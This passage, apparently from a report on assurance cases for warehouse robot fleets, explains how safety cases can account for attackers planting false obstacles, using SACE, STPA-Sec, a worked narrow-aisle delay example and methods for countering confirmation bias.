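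Official guidance is further along for the Cyber Resilience Act than for the Machinery Regulation. The Commission published its final guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, and the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes it for reducing the risk that routine security fixes create disproportionate paperwork. That should remove one reason to delay robot updates. For the Machinery Regulation, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes slow progress on the meaning of "substantial modification". Until the guide clarifies the term, an operator planning to change how its robots work among people should get the manufacturer's written view on whether the change would make the operator legally responsible for the machine.

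## Arguing that a particular fleet is safe against interference

Laws and standards set requirements for whole classes of machine, so a warehouse can buy compliant robots and still have an aisle where one false obstacle delays a hospital's order. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe and secure in a stated setting. A case that covers only safety is called a safety case. Military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear plants already need safety cases, according to *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013).

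A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the claim that robots stop for people might rest on 200 braking tests and an argument that those tests represent the warehouse's floor and the robots' loads. Anyone who doubts the claim can then check the tests and the argument separately.

### The steps of the York guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for building a safety case. The University of York first issued the guidance in 2022.

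The safety argument starts with a description of what the robot does by itself, where, and in which situations. This description needs to be detailed, because a list that mentions only "doors" would hide the fact that lidar may not detect a translucent one. For a warehouse, it would presumably include aisle widths, floor surfaces, people on foot and the busiest traffic.

The team then looks for hazards by examining each decision the robot makes and comparing the real situation with the robot's representation of it. A robot on its path may correctly detect an object, miss one, correctly find the path clear, or react to an object that is not there (a false obstacle). The printed extract from the guidance's robot example covers only the first three cases, so an operator who copied only that table would miss false obstacles. A separate example covers the fourth case for a car, which stops at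 a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist and risks being hit from behind.

The team next writes requirements, first for how the whole robot must behave and then for what each part must do. It also checks whether the chosen design could fail in new ways. One method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which specialists apply prompts such as "more" or "less" to each part of the design. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding the prompt "Erroneous but Credible", which fits a false obstacle where a pallet might stand.

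Evidence that a fleet is safe against interference can come from tests, simulations or mathematical proof. Tests on the warehouse floor are clearly relevant but cannot cover every situation. Simulations cover more situations, and a proof covers every situation in its model, but in both cases somebody has to show that the model resembles the warehouse.

Finally, the team has to argue that the evidence is sufficient by explaining why the tests cover enough of the requirements, situations and rare but serious events, and why the test conditions resemble real use. A separate part of the case covers what happens when the robot encounters conditions outside its intended use, such as a flooded aisle.

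The guidance has three gaps for a warehouse fleet. It covers a single system rather than several that work together, it stops before the system enters service, and none of its 31 activities is specifically about deliberate attack.

### Adding an attacker to the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues examine which claims an attacker would affect in an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump. The hazards stay the same, but their likelihood may change. They also warn that security problems can undermine the independence of safety barriers, which is one reason accident rates do not predict attacks.

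Suppose a fleet manager accepts an obstacle only if both a lidar and a ceiling camera report it, and each is wrong by accident once in 1,000 trips. If the errors are independent, both are wrong about once in a million trips. An intruder who controls the computer that receives both reports can falsify them together on the first trip, so the one-in-a-million figure, which may be right for accidents, does not apply to this attack.

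An attack can also suddenly become more likely when someone publishes a flaw that others can exploit. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore add claims about how the device will cope as attackers improve and its protections weaken. They also want the case to state who might attack and with what resources, and to give more attention to the supply chain and to information that would help an attacker. For a warehouse, that information would include the floor plan.

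In *Security-informed safety* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority considers a safety case incomplete and unconvincing unless it covers security. Operators had little guidance on how to structure an argument that combines the two, so the Safety-Critical Systems Club offers a framework in *Security Informed Safety* (2025).

One approach is to draw a security perimeter around the robots and analyse safety inside it as before. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) attributes this approach to the technical report IEC TR 63069. Safety engineers can keep their usual methods, but a dishonest employee is already inside the perimeter, and so is anyone who joins a robot's own Wi-Fi.

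In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher added malicious causes to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of a research road vehicle. They assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge, since anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. They concluded that falsified data sent to the planner could make the vehicle drive into obstacles its lidar had detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. They based these conclusions on an analysis of the design and did not carry out the attacks.

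Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses the operator wants to avoid and examines the commands that could lead to them. For each command, the team asks when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would do harm. STPA-Sec, which William Young and the MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson introduced, applies the method to security. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec concentrates on controlling vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats, because one control may work against several threats.

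In a warehouse, the command "leave this aisle" does harm if the aisle is clear. Requiring the robot to confirm an obstacle before turning back would help whether the false report of an obstacle came from malware, a laser or a dirty sensor. The method does not need an estimate of how often each attack happens, but lacking one makes it harder to decide which control to pay for first.

Applications of STPA to warehouse robots mostly concern accidents. A conference abstract from exida, a functional safety company, describes an STPA study of an AGV in a logistics warehouse. The study counts both injury and "loss of mission", such as reduced usability, so the same approach could include late orders. *Applying STPA on mixed fleet factory scenarios* examines collisions involving AMRs and finds that the fleet manager's choice of routes can improve safety significantly. *Runtime Safety Engineering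 for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), from Amazon Robotics, proposes using STPA to design a supervisor that checks robots while they work, but it is still in development.

Javed, Ul Muram and colleagues come closest to a full case in *Safe and secure platooning of automated guided vehicles in Industry 4.0* (2021). They analysed hazards and threats for AGVs travelling in convoy, built assurance cases for safety and security, and used a simulated copy of the system to keep the cases up to date. They demonstrated the approach for a quarry, which has more room for detours than a warehouse with narrow aisles.

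### Why average delay is a poor pass mark

The figures in this example are illustrative. A warehouse has 24 aisles, each 45 metres long and one robot wide, and its robots travel at 1.5 metres per second. The operator wants to show that **a single false obstacle cannot cause a collision or delay an urgent order by more than 60 seconds**.

The route through the next aisle is 51 metres long, including 3 metres across at each end. As in the earlier example aisle, a robot that has to back out from x metres in loses

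(51 − 45 + 2x) / 1.5

seconds. If the block appears at a random point, the average loss is 34 seconds, well within the limit. The robot also stays within the limit along 93% of the aisle. But in the last 3 metres it loses between 60 and 64 seconds, and an attacker who knows the floor plan will choose those 3 metres. Neither a good average nor a rule that 90% of trials must pass would protect the urgent order.

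Hawkins and colleagues mention a similar choice for self-driving cars, which some people would judge in specific scenarios instead of by average performance, to distribute risk more fairly among road users. In a warehouse, there is a second reason to judge robots this way, because an attacker can choose the scenario.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) organises tests by situation, using an AGV that patrols warehouse rooms joined by automatic doors. Weighting each situation by its frequency makes sense for accidents, but an attacker may cause the worst situation deliberately, so the operator should look at that one when assessing attacks.

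An attacker with enough access can always cause a longer delay, so a safety case with a worst-case pass mark has to assume a limit on what the attacker can do. This claim therefore covers only one false obstacle. Average delay is still useful for estimating the time lost to ordinary obstructions over a year.

### A worked fragment for narrow aisles

The aisles fail the test, so the operator adds two cross-passages to each, dividing it into sections of 15 metres. A robot now has to back up at most 15 metres, and the longest calculated delay falls from 64 to 24 seconds. The cross-passages take up some storage space. The operator could instead keep urgent orders out of the long aisles, a restriction that Hawkins and colleagues would call a reduced operating domain.

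The table sets out the argument for the altered site. Every number is illustrative, and nobody has tested this case in a real warehouse.

| Sub-claim | Test | Pass mark | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another route always exists | Block each floor cell in turn in software | Every packing station stays reachable | Both docking bays at each station are in use |
| The detour is short | Simulate a block ahead of the robot at every half-metre of every aisle, then repeat the 20 worst cases on the floor | At most 30 seconds lost in every trial | No robot or pallet blocks the way back |
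| The robot decides quickly | Time its response when the network is busiest | At most 10 seconds in every trial | The obstacle does not flicker and force repeated planning |
| Traffic adds little | Replay the busiest recorded hour and search for the worst moment to attack | At most 20 seconds added in every trial | The coming season is no busier than that hour |
| Nothing collides | Make the robot brake, reverse and turn with a test dummy or a second robot in its way | No contact in any trial | The intruder cannot change the safety-rated scanner's settings |
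| A second false obstacle raises an alarm | Have staff insert two within 10 minutes | An alert within 30 seconds every time | The intruder does not control the computer that raises alerts |

The three time limits add up to 60 seconds. The operator should set them before testing, because a near miss can make it tempting to relax a limit. The detour test covers 2,160 positions, spaced half a metre apart. This spacing is small enough because moving the robot by one step changes the calculated delay by only 0.7 seconds, and the 30-second mark leaves a margin of 6 seconds.

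The assumption that the way back stays clear is probably the easiest to break. In an aisle one robot wide, a second robot behind the first stops it from reversing. The fleet manager could admit only one robot to a section while an urgent order is inside, but this would slow other work. The operator would have to repeat the traffic test with that rule in force.

The collision trials alone cannot prove much. If 300 randomly chosen trials produce no contact, the true contact rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker would not choose conditions at random, so the trials should use the heaviest loads, the highest speeds and the most slippery floor that the site allows. Most of the confidence in the fleet's safety has to come from the scanner's certified design and its independence from the cost map.

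No such independent device supports the delay claim. Only the planner and the fleet manager can keep an urgent order on time, so the operator has to test them directly. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) similarly shows that existing methods can support the use of an autonomous robot on a nuclear site, but that a gap remains when the autonomy itself has to provide the safety function.

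The last row limits the claim rather than ruling out a second attack, because an intruder who can add one false obstacle can probably add another on the detour. Staff also need a response that does not make the problem worse, since closing the aisle as a dead zone could delay the order longer than the false obstacle did.

### Confirmation bias, and ways to counter it

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias, poor guidance and weak treatment of uncertainty among the criticisms of assurance cases. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), Leveson argues that developers should instead try to show when a system becomes unsafe.

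*CoDefeater* (2024) gives the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of this bias. The crash killed all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

One response is independent challenge, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a high-risk design may need reviewers from a different organisation. But *Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end, when changes are presumably more expensive. It also describes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. In the warehouse, a colleague could use the same simulator to try to delay an urgent order by more than 60 seconds. The operator could reward success, so that someone on site benefits from finding the flaw.

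A second reply is to record doubts, which specialists call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes reasons to believe a claim is false from reasons to doubt the support for it. A trial with a 71-second delay would show that the warehouse claim is false, while finding that the simulator ignores wheel slip would only weaken the evidence. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team has to refute a doubt, reduce its effect or openly accept what remains.

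Recording doubts can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, confirmation bias can affect the search for doubts. A team might list only objections it can easily answer, which makes the case look stronger than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning and assumptions behind each doubt and its possible impact, especially when the team dismisses it. A reviewer can then check the dismissal and reopen the doubt if conditions change.

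A third reply is to update the case after incidents. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related part changes or new information about threats appears. The example fleet should have a review after new racking, a supplier's security advisory or an unexplained late order. Dividing the case into modules could reduce the work. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) explores this approach with AGVs in a laboratory, using "safety contracts" for parts of the system. If each contract states what a part guarantees and under which assumptions, new racking should require fresh tests only where an assumption has changed.

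### Evidence that assurance cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases reduce accidents or attacks. None of the work described here compares accident or attack rates at similar sites with and without them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* draws on the views of practitioners and safety experts, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also studies the people who use them. Such research can show whether people find the method useful, but their confidence in a case could result from confirmation bias.

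Directly comparing warehouses with and without a case would be difficult because serious incidents are rare. For example, if a warehouse without a case had one serious interference incident every 50 years, and a good case halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,350 years of warehouse operation in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sites that volunteer to write a case may also be more careful in other ways, which would make cases look more effective than they are.

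There is better evidence that the analysis behind a case can lead to design changes. The HAZOP of the research road vehicle led Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher to recommend checks that the camera feed is live and its image is good enough, although this does not show that the checks prevented an accident.

An operator can test its own review in a similar way by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the safety case, such as a blocked cross-passage or a test that leaves out the busiest hour. If reviewers who do not know about the planted weaknesses find only two out of five, they have probably missed real ones too.
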